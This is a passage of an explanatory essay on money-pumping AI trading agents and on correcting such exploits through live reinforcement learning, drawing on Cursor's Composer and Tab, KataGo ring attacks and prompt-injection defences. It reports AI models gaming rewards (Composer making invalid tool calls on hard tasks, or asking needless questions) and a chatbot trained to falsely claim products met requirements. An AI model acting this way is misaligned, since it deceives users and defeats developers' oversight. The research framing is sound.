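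An AI judge could rate trades in place of customers, and it would gain nothing from them. However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models were worse at judging problems they couldn't fix on their own. When one model was the judge, it picked the corrected revision 88% of the time if it could have fixed the problem without help, and 72% of the time if it had needed the user's comment. If this extends to trading, a judge with the same weaknesses as the agent would miss some of the trades that most need correcting.

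### Ratings given after the outcome

Some of these problems arise because people rate a response before they know its consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop in which a chatbot answered questions about products whose features the customer couldn't see. They trained one version on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after the simulated customer had learned something about how the purchase turned out. A larger language model played the customers during training.

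They then tried both versions on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and questioned the chatbot before deciding whether to buy. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, then rated the service again and chose whether to keep the product. The researchers also gave each decision an objective score: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

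| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Objective score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

A developer looking only at the immediate ratings would have seen no real difference between the two chatbots, but people advised by the first did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. That chatbot had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't, so the losses came from deception, not exploitation in the strict sense. The experiment still supports the broader case for waiting, because the loss from a round trip also shows up only later.

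OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the GPT-4o affair, saying in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help when bad advice harms the users themselves. It would not help the shop with the lamp, because later feedback is better only if it comes from whoever was harmed, and the customer who made $2 will be just as satisfied in a month.

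The shop's accounts would do this job better than any rating, since they show the lamp back on the shelf and $2 missing. But they don't show which trade was the mistake. Selling the lamp for $5 was the mistake if it was worth $7, and buying it back for $7 was the mistake if it was worth $5. A developer that penalised both trades equally would also discourage the sensible one. To penalise only the mistake, somebody has to decide what the lamp is worth and score every trade against that figure. An agent trained on those scores would learn not to sell below the figure or buy above it, a consistency that the two customers' ratings failed to teach.

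## Reinforcement learning on live users, and how fast it works

Scoring an agent's trades correctly doesn't protect users until the developer trains on the scores and releases the new weights. The fastest published methods do this within hours. They come from the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which repeatedly updates two of its models using programmers' reactions to them. Neither model buys or sells anything, but the updates show how quickly mistakes in deployment can lead to changes in a released model, and which mistakes are visible enough to do so.

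### From a programmer's reaction to new weights

Composer is Cursor's model for agents that read files, run commands and edit code on a programmer's instructions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor updates it:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the model's work.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version and turns the users' responses into rewards.
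3. The training program calculates from those rewards how to adjust all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, whose conversations supply the data for the next cycle.

A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Users get them through Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

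Sending the new weights to servers takes little of that time. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks says that the weights of Composer 2 fill about a terabyte, but a single training step changes only some of them. Sending only the changes cuts the transfer to perhaps a twentieth of the size, and they usually reach servers on the other side of the world in under a minute. Most of the five hours must therefore be spent collecting responses, computing the update and testing the result.

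Cursor does most of Composer's training on simulated programming tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that even the later Composer 2.5 went through reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of Cursor's own tools. Jackson and colleagues add live training because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in the interview that another reason is that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulation and then try tricks that raise its reward there. But he says live training can't build a model from nothing, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give it feedback.

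Cursor tested live training on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, which Jackson and colleagues report without sample sizes or margins of error. Part of Composer's reward came from its edits, so the test partly measured what Cursor had trained the model to do. OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update had the same weakness.

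### Why the data must be fresh and plentiful

Cursor's other loop is simpler and faster. Its Tab model predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Jain gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

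0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A model trained on this reward should make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and other factors. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and nearly all the gain came from leaving out unwanted ones.

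To improve the model, Cursor uses a result called the policy gradient theorem. It gives the direction in which the average reward J rises fastest:

∇J = E[∇log π(a | s) × R(s, a)].

Here s is the situation (the state of the user's code), a is what the model does, π(a | s) is the probability that it does a in situation s, and R is the reward. The training program can estimate the right-hand side from records of what the model did and how users responded. The average must be over actions taken by the model being updated, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to get fresh records.

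Training on records from an earlier version of an agent can overcorrect a fault. Suppose an agent earns −1 for accepting a bad trade offer and 0 for refusing it, and training adjusts its log odds of accepting. If the agent accepts with probability p, the correct gradient is −p(1 − p). If the records come from an earlier version that accepted with probability q, the same calculation gives −q(1 − p). With q at 0.5 and p already down to 0.1, the correct gradient is −0.09, but the old records give −0.45, which is five times too large. As p approaches zero, the correct gradient also approaches zero, while the one from the old records approaches −0.5. Training would keep pushing against a fault that had already gone, and through the shared weights it might make the agent refuse good offers too. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on another version's data risks strengthening a behaviour past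 the point where it helps.

The research firm SemiAnalysis describes training systems that update the weights while the model is still working on a task, so that each record mixes output from several versions of the model. Training still works when the records are slightly old, but it gets worse when they are too old. Composer's live loop avoids this problem by keeping its data fully or almost fully current, but Cassano says that processors then sit idle for long periods while they wait for data.

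Developers also need a lot of this data because users' responses are a noisy guide to quality. If 10% of conversations normally produce a dissatisfied message, a 3.13% relative cut would bring the rate to about 9.69%. To tell those two rates apart with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors), a developer would need about 72,000 conversations with each version.

Dzhulgakov explains that in simulation, the model can make 16 or even 128 attempts at the same task. The training program can then compare the good attempts with the bad ones, so the difficulty of the task cancels out. A live user's request normally gets only one attempt. If the user is pleased, the model may have done well or the task may have been easy, and it takes a very large number of conversations to tell which. Live training is fast, but it lacks the repeated attempts that make a task "grindable" in Patel's sense.

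### How Composer gamed its reward

A model trained on a reward can find ways to raise its score without doing better work. Jackson and colleagues describe two that Composer found during live training.

Composer uses tools to do things like read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

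Training could produce the broken requests without any plan, although Jackson and colleagues call them deliberate. Suppose genuine attempts at a hard task succeed 20% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. Their average reward is −0.6, so training makes genuine attempts less likely. The probabilities of everything the model might do add up to 1, so broken requests become more likely even though no update rewards them. A developer of shopping agents could cause a similar problem by leaving cancelled orders out of its training data. Its agents might learn to place orders and cancel them, at the user's expense, whenever a purchase looked likely to go badly.

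In the other case, Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Cursor wants the model to ask when an instruction is ambiguous, but the reward function never discouraged further questions. Without a change, the share of replies containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share.

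A trading agent penalised for bad purchases but not for missed ones could develop the same fault. It could ask "are you sure?" about every offer and never buy anything. No trader could money-pump it, and it would pass any test for cyclic trades, but it would be useless to its owner. A test for exploitability therefore needs to include offers the agent should accept.

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every stage from data collection to reward calculation may contain a flaw. But they argue that gaming is "harder for the model to get away with" than in simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and complain when it isn't, which helps developers find the flaws that the model is exploiting.

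The two cases only partly support this argument. Users' responses did not correct either fault through the reward. Engineers caught the excess of questions by watching a metric that the reward left out, which they could also do in a simulation. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they found the broken requests. They also argue that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward truly captures what users want, but gaming casts doubt on whether it does.

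Their argument is stronger for code than for most other work, because a programmer soon notices when a program doesn't run and has no reason to be pleased about it. Users of the sycophantic GPT-4o did not object in this way, and the customer who profited from the lamp would have no reason to complain.

### Which exploits the loop could catch

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so it could learn from an exploit that hurts the user, shows up in their edits or messages within that time, and happens often enough to stand out from the noise.

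A coding agent could make this kind of round trip without a trader. Suppose it prefers library B to library C because B is smaller, A to B because A is faster, and C to A because C has better documentation. Over an hour it rewrites a program from C to B, then to A, then back to C. The programmer pays for three rewrites and ends up with the original code. None of the edits has lasted and the programmer will probably complain, so both signals would count against the behaviour.

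Suppose the agent moves the program to a different cloud hosting company each month, rotating among three, and pays a small setup fee each time. After three months the program is back with the first company. Every edit worked and stayed in place for weeks, so the loop would record three successes, while the fees would appear on a bill that Cursor never sees.

The deadline is even shorter for autocomplete. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source reproduction of the Tab loop, a suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't accept it within 10 seconds. That is long enough to judge whether a line of code looks right, but far too short to learn what problems it will cause.

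A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, pointed out that people may also accept a suggestion because changing it would take more work than keeping it. Another commenter there listed later evidence that would be a better measure of quality: whether the code survived review, whether it was still running two months later, and how many incidents it caused. The same commenter noted that large companies object fiercely to anyone training on their data, so the developer may be unable to use this evidence.

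A rare exploit would have little effect on an update even if a user complained about it, so the loop is more likely to correct exploits that have already spread.

A model that nearly always falls for the trick would also be slow to change. Suppose that, in Shapira and colleagues' formula, each training cycle multiplies the odds of accepting the offer by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. An agent that starts out accepting 999 times in 1,000 would still accept nearly half the time after 14 cycles, or about three days, and would take 23 cycles, or almost five days, to get down to 1%. This assumes that every batch contains enough exploited conversations, including some in which the agent refused, to show that refusing scores better.

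The loop may get slower as agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Cassano says that Cursor has been trying to shorten the interval between updates but will eventually have to lengthen it. Feedback would be rarer but would cover finished work. A user who judged a whole day's purchases might notice a round trip that looked harmless one trade at a time.

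But a verdict on a whole day's work doesn't show which step was wrong. Cassano calls this the credit assignment problem and says it gets harder as the task gets longer. The same problem came up with the lamp in the shop's accounts.

### The time between updates

Most developers change their models far less often than Cursor. Jain says other providers of language models mostly train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' work, and release a new model every few months. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, criticises developers who largely ignore the rewards their deployed systems receive, which it says leaves performance "on the table indefinitely".

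Some developers use live data to retrain a model several times. Cognition, the company behind the Windsurf code editor, built a model that looks for bugs in programmers' changes. According to *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026), the company's staff tried each version, and their complaints shaped the next. Early versions reported too many false bugs, so the developers changed the reward to put more weight on the accuracy of the bugs it reported than on finding every bug. When testers said the model would have dismissed some of its reports if it had looked up a variable's definition, the developers gave it tools to do that and retrained it. This process is slower than Cursor's, but the testers could explain what caused an error, which is very hard to infer from a stream of accepted and rejected edits.

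GitHub also describes several major updates to the model that suggests edits in its Copilot coding tool. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claimed a shorter update cycle for Grok 4.20, a chatbot model it released in public beta on February 17, 2026. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026) reports that Musk confirmed weekly upgrades in March, and AIgazine describes a weekly cycle of releasing the model, collecting feedback, learning from it and running A/B tests. Neither source is strong, and neither shows how much of each upgrade came from training on users' responses.

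The table below shows what a trader could do in each of these intervals. The figures are illustrative and based on a trade taking ten seconds, the trader keeping 100 conversations going at once, and every agent accepting every offer. At that rate, the trader completes 12,000 rounds of the three-computer cycle an hour.

| Model or route | Time between updates | Rounds one trader could complete |
|---|---|---|
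| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | 18,000 to 24,000 |
| Cursor Composer | About 5 hours | 60,000 |
| Grok 4.20 during its beta | A week, according to Musk | 2 million |
| From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 | About five weeks | 10 million |
| Major updates to GPT-4o, May 2024 to April 2025 | About two months on average | 17 million |
| New named models at most other developers, according to Jain | A few months | 26 million in three months |

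At three dollars a round, the trader would make $180,000 between two versions of Composer. The intervals between weight updates also understate the delay, because a particular fault may take many updates to disappear or may never produce a usable signal. The developers of a strong Go program spent months training it against one published attack. Retraining a model from scratch would take at least as long as the slowest of these routes.

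A spending limit, a block on repeat purchases or an overnight change to the system prompt would probably stop the trader well before the next update. Even a model that learns from live users has to rely on such measures for protection in the first hours. Training matters afterwards because these measures don't remove the cycle from the model's weights.

Frequent updates also change the model that a trader is trying to exploit. An exploit that depends on a narrow range of wording or prices may stop working after a few cycles even if nobody has noticed it. Each new version may also have a weakness that the previous one didn't. Cursor's tests before release look for worse programming, so they could easily miss a change in how the model ranks three libraries.

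### Newer loops

Cursor's data is now also used to train models that do more than write code. SpaceX has bought Cursor for $60 billion, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, and runs it alongside SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of their first joint model, Grok 4.5. It is intended for finance and legal work as well as software, and Cursor says its training included trillions of tokens recording real work between developers and agents. In August the companies released Grok 4.6, which Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes as particularly focused on long-running agents.

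Experience in deployment changes a model more slowly this way, but the effects extend to more kinds of work. A mistake that an agent made in a programmer's project could influence how a later model handles a contract. Whether the influence is good depends on whether the developers filter or score the records before the model learns from them.

Trajectory, an 18-person startup, sells a similar process to other companies. UA.News' *Trajectory raises $45M in Series A round* explains that a business connects an open-source model to its own application, collects feedback on the model's work and uses Trajectory's platform to retrain it. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, and Rogo, which makes them for financial analysts, use the platform. Specialists such as doctors and lawyers can define what counts as good work.

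A business that retrains its own model avoids some obstacles that a developer like Anthropic or OpenAI faces, because it already has the records of its losses. UA.News doesn't say how often the customers retrain, so it's unclear whether they could respond to an exploit in hours or weeks. As with fine-tuning, retraining would protect only the business that did it.

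## Does correcting one exploit protect against the next?

Training a model to resist one exploit may not protect it against the next, even when the developer has a record of the exploit, the right to use it and a fast way to train on it. A Go program repeatedly lost to new attacks after its developer trained it against a known one. Language models retrained against manipulation have held up better in some tests, and larger models choose more consistently even though nobody has exploited them. The most direct experiment would train an agent to resist one money pump and then offer it others, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

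### Ten goods and 45 choices

Suppose an agent chooses between ten goods, two at a time, and a coin toss permanently fixes its preference on each pair. There are 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. The preferences within each set of three can take eight equally likely forms, two of which are cycles, so on average 30 of the 120 sets are cyclic.

A trader finds one of these cycles and exploits it. The developer then trains the agent to reverse its choice on one of the three pairs, from A over B to B over A. This removes the exploited cycle, but A and B also appear together in seven other triples, one for each remaining good. For a third good D, the correction removes a cycle if the agent prefers B to D and D to A, and creates one if it prefers A to D and D to B. Each case has a probability of one in four, so on average the correction removes 1.75 cycles from the seven triples and creates 1.75.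 The average net gain is the one cycle that the trader had already exploited, and in the worst case the correction creates seven new ones.

A developer that could see all 45 choices would do better. Count how many of the other nine goods each good beats. Reversing a choice of A over B changes the number of cyclic triples by

(wins of A − 1) − wins of B.

Every cycle contains at least one pair in which the losing good has at least as many wins as the winning good, because the win counts can't keep falling all the way around. Reversing that pair always reduces the total number of cyclic triples by at least one. Ten goods can have at most 40 cyclic triples, so at most 40 well-chosen corrections would remove them all. But the trader's record shows only three of the 45 choices between pairs of goods, and an agent that traded 500 goods would have 124,750 such choices.

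A different agent might give each of the ten goods a score and always choose the one with the higher score. Its preferences can't form a cycle, because the ten scores determine all 45 pairwise choices. If training lowers A's score, it lowers A relative to all nine other goods at once.

Real agents probably fall somewhere between the two, and the effect of a correction depends on what caused the cycle. Jay chose among jobs in a cycle because he let the size of the pay gap decide whether he chose by pay or by interest, and he applied that rule to every pair. If he learned to value interesting work at a fixed amount of pay, he would also stop choosing in cycles among jobs he had never considered. If he learned only to turn down the dull job whenever the stimulating one was available, he would still choose in cycles among other jobs.

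The same is true of a neural network. As the formula for a single training step showed, learning from one trade improves another only if both push the shared weights in broadly the same direction. Nobody can work out in advance how much two trades overlap in a large model, so finding out requires experiments.

### KataGo and the ring-shaped groups

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when researchers attacked it, learns mainly by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. At 64 visits or more it is superhuman. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues nevertheless trained an attacker that beat a 2022 version in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, and in 72% at ten million. Amateurs can beat the attacker, but it defeats KataGo because KataGo treats groups of stones that form a ring as safe when they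 are close to capture. Researchers call these attacks cyclic because of the ring, and the term is unrelated to cyclic preferences.

KataGo always plays to win, so its weakness is an error of judgment. But Go is a good place to test how well correcting one exploit protects against others, because most of what is needed for a lost game to change the model's weights is already in place. The program records every game, the rules determine who lost, no customer owns the data, and the penalty is obvious.

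The same project had found a simpler exploit in how KataGo passed its turn. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes a hard-coded rule that stopped it by forbidding KataGo to pass while it has legal moves outside its own territory. The rule covers all such cases because a programmer can define them exactly. Nobody had a similar rule for ring-shaped groups, so KataGo's developer turned to training.

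From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games began from hand-written positions based on the attack. The developer added more positions as online players found other versions of the ring, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo playing without search was beating the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the network from December 2023, after a year of this training. The original attacker's win rate against it was 0%. They then trained the attacker further against the new network, and its win rate rose to 91%, or 65% when KataGo searched 4,096 visits. They reported that this took 8% of the computing power used for the defence. The attacker still used a ring, with only slight changes to its strategy.

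A second attacker, trained from an earlier starting point, found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to the training data. This worked as well as the first correction had. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the other attacker lost all 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which made a bigger ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

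The developer may have corrected too slowly and with too few examples. Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough method, training a defender and an attacker against each other in turn for nine rounds. In the defender's rounds, 18% of its games were against the latest attacker and the rest were against itself. The defender learned to beat each attacker within a round, usually winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating earlier attackers, probably because games against them stayed in its training data.

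The final defender still lost to the attacker trained against it in the ninth round. It also lost to two attackers that had not taken part in the nine rounds, at least when its search was limited. Those two attackers' win rates fell to 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website.

| KataGo network | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
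|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original | – | 97% | – |
| December 2023, one year of defence | Original, trained further | – | 65% | 27% |
| December 2023 | New type (gifts of stones) | 91% | – | – |
| May 2024, defended against both | The same two attackers | 0% (gifts) | 3% (ring) | – |
| May 2024 | Newly trained ring attacker | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | – | 59% | 42% |
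| After nine rounds | First separate attacker | 81% | 4% | – |
| After nine rounds | Second separate attacker | 91% | 5% | – |

All the attackers searched 600 visits per move, and a dash means that the combination is not among the results reported here.

Training did increase the compute needed for a successful attack. The original attacker took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) to train, and what it learned against a weak KataGo that barely searched soon worked against a strong one. The two separate attackers on the nine-round defender took 1,401 and 2,434 GPU-days, and neither won more than 5% of games at 4,096 visits. Only the ninth-round attacker did better, winning 59% of games compared with the original attacker's 97%. Its training took 7,337 GPU-days, counting all the rounds before it, which is 3.3 times as much as the original attacker's.

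Attacks did not become steadily harder, however. The ring attacker that beat the December 2023 network took 1,098 GPU-days of extra training, while the stronger one that beat the May 2024 network took 293. At low search, the first separate attacker learned to beat the nine-round defender sooner than the original had learned to beat the undefended network. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, needed more than 20 attempts to copy the December attack but copied the later one, with the bigger ring, after two failures.

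The defence also weakened the network's ordinary play. The nine-round defender lost 66% of its games against the original 2022 network at 4,096 visits each.

The ring attacks look alike to people. An amateur who has learned to answer one can almost certainly answer the rest, because the answer is always to capture the stones inside the ring before the ring itself is captured. For KataGo, each variation in the ring's size, position or contents was partly a new problem. Yudkowsky's expectation about drivers of red and blue cars did not hold here. KataGo learned many separate lessons about rings, apparently without learning the general concept.

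It is unclear why correcting one exploit didn't protect KataGo against the next. KataGo's developer suspected the network's convolutional design, which builds up a view of the board from small neighbouring patches and might struggle to follow a large ring. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a transformer to play Go. Transformers, the design behind language models, can relate distant points directly. An attacker trained further against this program won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% at 512 visits. The researchers now suspect self-play training, since a program that plays only against itself may never need to learn what a ring is.

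Later defences have not clearly solved the problem. In 2024, Wu and colleagues published a hybrid of the two designs that was more robust than an ordinary network of similar size but still failed on some ring positions. A 2026 release of KataGo added experimental support for training transformers, and the release notes don't mention ring attacks.

How much of this applies to trading agents depends on how similar preference cycles are to rings. Recognising a threatened ring requires a difficult reading of the whole board, while recognising a round trip among three computers requires only remembering three trades. However, a trader would not need thousands of GPU-days to find a new cycle, because an agent with a public chat window will answer questions about its preferences. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and over nine rounds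 the attackers' training used 18 times as much computing power as the defenders'. They suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In the 2025 conference version, they also suggest finding training methods that generalise better from fewer attacks.

### Language models retrained against manipulation

Developers of language models have had more practice at retraining against manipulation than developers of Go-playing programs. One of their main concerns is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or message that an agent will read, as dishonest sellers did in the simulated restaurant market. Prompt injection is deception, so it isn't strictly exploitation, but efforts against it provide evidence about how far correcting one exploit protects against others.

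OpenAI described one such effort for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser. The company's own automated testing uncovered a new class of prompt injections, so it did not have to wait for a customer to report a loss. OpenAI then released a model trained against these attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it, an approach it calls a rapid response loop. In a post from December 2025, quoted by Fortune (2025), the company compared prompt injection to scams and said that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI evidently doesn't expect training on one class of attack to protect against the next.

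The best evidence of wider protection comes from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which trained a language model and an attacking model together. The attacker looked for prompts that would draw harmful answers from the language model, which learned to refuse them. After training, the language model was tested on three published attack methods that hadn't been used in training. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, alongside results for Self-RedTeam, a competing training method.

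| Outside attack | Untrained model | Self-RedTeam | Trained with the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method, readable prompts | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Second method, readable prompts | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| Third method | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

Some of the protection therefore carried over to attacks that the model had not trained on. It carried over best to attacks that use readable prompts, the kind the training was designed to resist. Against the third method, Self-RedTeam did slightly better. Similarly, if Jay learned a fixed price for interesting work, the lesson would help him most with choices like the ones he had practised, and less with a choice between jobs that differed only in their holidays.

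These tests are less severe than those KataGo failed. The outside methods adapt their prompts to the model they are attacking, but the attackers that beat KataGo had trained for hundreds of GPU-days against the finished network. A 7% success rate may also be too high where attackers can retry without penalty. If a shopping agent fell for 7% of a trader's offers and the trader could keep trying in new conversations, the trader would need about 14 attempts on average to succeed.

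Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes testing defences for its Gemini models, first with attacks that ignore the defence and then with attacks that adapt to it. The company also fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on attacks and tested it against adaptive ones. KataGo shows why testing with adaptive attacks matters. Its December 2023 network had a perfect record against the attack it had trained on, so a developer who tested only that attack would have thought the problem solved.

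*AutoDojo* (2026) introduces a benchmark that searches for new attacks on whatever defence an agent currently uses. If a developer retrains a detector on those attacks, the search starts again against the retrained detector. The defences that held up best in its tests restricted which sources an agent could use to fill in the details of an action, such as the recipient of a payment, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

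Like the rule against passing in Go, a program that stops a shop's agent from buying an item back at a loss works in cases nobody had seen before. It can handle a new offer because it checks the trade and ignores the wording, but it would miss a kind of loss that its programmer had not defined.

### Consistency that nobody trained for

Models may become consistent for reasons unrelated to exploitation. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models, 18 of them open-source, on 500 descriptions of possible events, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two events it would prefer, presenting the pair in both orders, to estimate how often it chose each one.

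They then tried to explain the answers with a utility for each event. In their model, the utility of event x varies from one answer to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability that a language model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a score into a probability. This probability exceeds one half only when μ(x) is larger than μ(y), so the fitted model always implies a single ranking. The closer it comes to predicting the answers, the more coherent they are. Larger models fitted better, and they gave more decisive answers. The probability that three events formed a cycle fell sharply with scale, to below 1% in the largest.

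In the ten-goods model, random choices gave a cyclic share of 25%, so this is a large improvement. Part of it may come from the model becoming more decisive. If a model has one underlying ranking and follows it on each pair with probability p, its sampled answers about any three goods form a cycle with probability p(1 − p). This is 25% at p = 0.5, 9% at 0.9, and just under 1% at 0.99, so a model could go from 9% to 1% by following the same ranking more reliably. But decisiveness alone can't explain the result, because an agent with random but fixed preferences is completely decisive and still has cycles in a quarter of its triples.

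Nobody had run a money pump on these models over parrots or property rights, so the finding counts against the prediction that optimisation makes agents coherent mainly where exploitation is likely. It fits Yudkowsky's view better, since consistency seems to have spread from ordinary training to questions that training had no special reason to cover. But most people's opinions about such events are fairly consistent, and larger models may simply reproduce them more accurately. In that case a model would also inherit the public's inconsistencies, including the ones in the Allais paradox.

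A trader could still find cycles even if they were rare. Five hundred events make about 20.7 million triples, so if 1% were cyclic, there would be about 207,000 cycles. A trader who tested triples at random, with three questions each, would expect to find a cycle after about 300 questions. Many of these cycles would involve events the model barely distinguishes, so it might refuse to pay a fee for the next trade.

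Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model's preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly. This reduced political bias, including in scenarios that were not in the training data, and is some of the most encouraging evidence that a correction to preferences can generalise. But the retraining changed which outcomes the model favoured, and a model can change its political preferences while keeping the same number of cycles in them.

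Later work mostly confirms that models answer questionnaires consistently, but casts doubt on how much this means. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models in four areas: religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and the models passed checks for transitivity. Size made little difference in this group. Qwen3.5-9B, with about 9 billion weights, scored 93.6%, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 93.4%. But when researchers used these rankings in experiments on behaviour, they found a gap between the models' utilities and what the models did. If that gap extends to trading, consistent answers to a questionnaire would be little evidence of whether an agent resists a money pump.

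Another objection is that a model's preferences may depend on context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models ranked countries differently in different deployment settings. It then fitted separate utilities for each setting, with "no change" set to zero in all of them, to compare their size as well as their order. A model could pass every test of transitivity within each setting and still be exploitable across settings. If the agent in a travel app prefers hotel X to hotel Y and the same model in a shopping app prefers Y to X, a trader with access to both can take a fee for each exchange, much as a trader could have exploited the two bicycle agents with different prices.

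Choices between events also involve no money, while a money pump depends on how much an agent will pay. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that no single stable utility, measured in dollars, could produce the numerical judgments that language models give. An agent could rank three computers consistently and still name prices for swapping them that don't add up, for example $10 to go from C to B, $10 from B to A, and $30 to go directly from C to A.

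That agent can lose money even without a cycle in its ranking. A trader could sell it the direct swap from C to A for $30 when two smaller swaps at $10 each would have had the same result. Whether it ends up below its starting point depends on what it will accept to swap back. If it would accept $10 for each swap back, from A to B and from B to C, the trader makes $10 on the round trip.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work in which the apparent consistency of models' values also depended strongly on the method of questioning. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) proposes a stricter test that uses graded versions of the same event. It took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and built 146 seven-step ladders, in which each step strengthens or weakens the feature that makes the outcome attractive. A coherent model should prefer the more attractive step in every pair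 from the same ladder. This test could show when a model responds to an event's topic but overlooks its size, which comparisons between unrelated events might miss.

Developers could also train for consistency directly, without waiting for anyone to exploit a model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) studies methods that reward a model for giving answers that predict one another. The paper's algorithm picks one question, has the model answer it again given its answers to all the others, and repeats this many times. Applied to the ten goods, it would have the model reconsider each of the 45 choices given its answers to the other 44.

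Qiu and colleagues prove that these methods favour sets of answers with short descriptions. A ranking of ten goods takes about 22 yes-or-no facts to specify, since there are 3.6 million possible orders, while an arbitrary set of choices between pairs takes 45. The methods may still not favour rankings, because the measure of description length depends on how predictable the answers are to the original model. If a model has learned from human text that people choose jobs the way Jay does, his cycle may be highly predictable, and the method could preserve it. Qiu and colleagues are also concerned with accuracy on questions that have right answers, and by "coherence" they don't mean satisfying the axioms of expected utility.

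### Training on computers, testing on hotel rooms

An experiment could settle much of this by penalising an agent for being exploited in one class of goods and testing it on others. Researchers would start with an agent that accepts money pumps fairly often and measure how often it completes a losing loop of trades in computers, hotel rooms and phone contracts. They would then train it with a penalty for losing loops that involve computers. A second copy would train on the same number of computer trades without any loops, to show how much of the improvement came from extra practice at trading.

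A simple measure of generalisation would be

g = (fall in the loop rate for hotel rooms) / (fall in the loop rate for computers).

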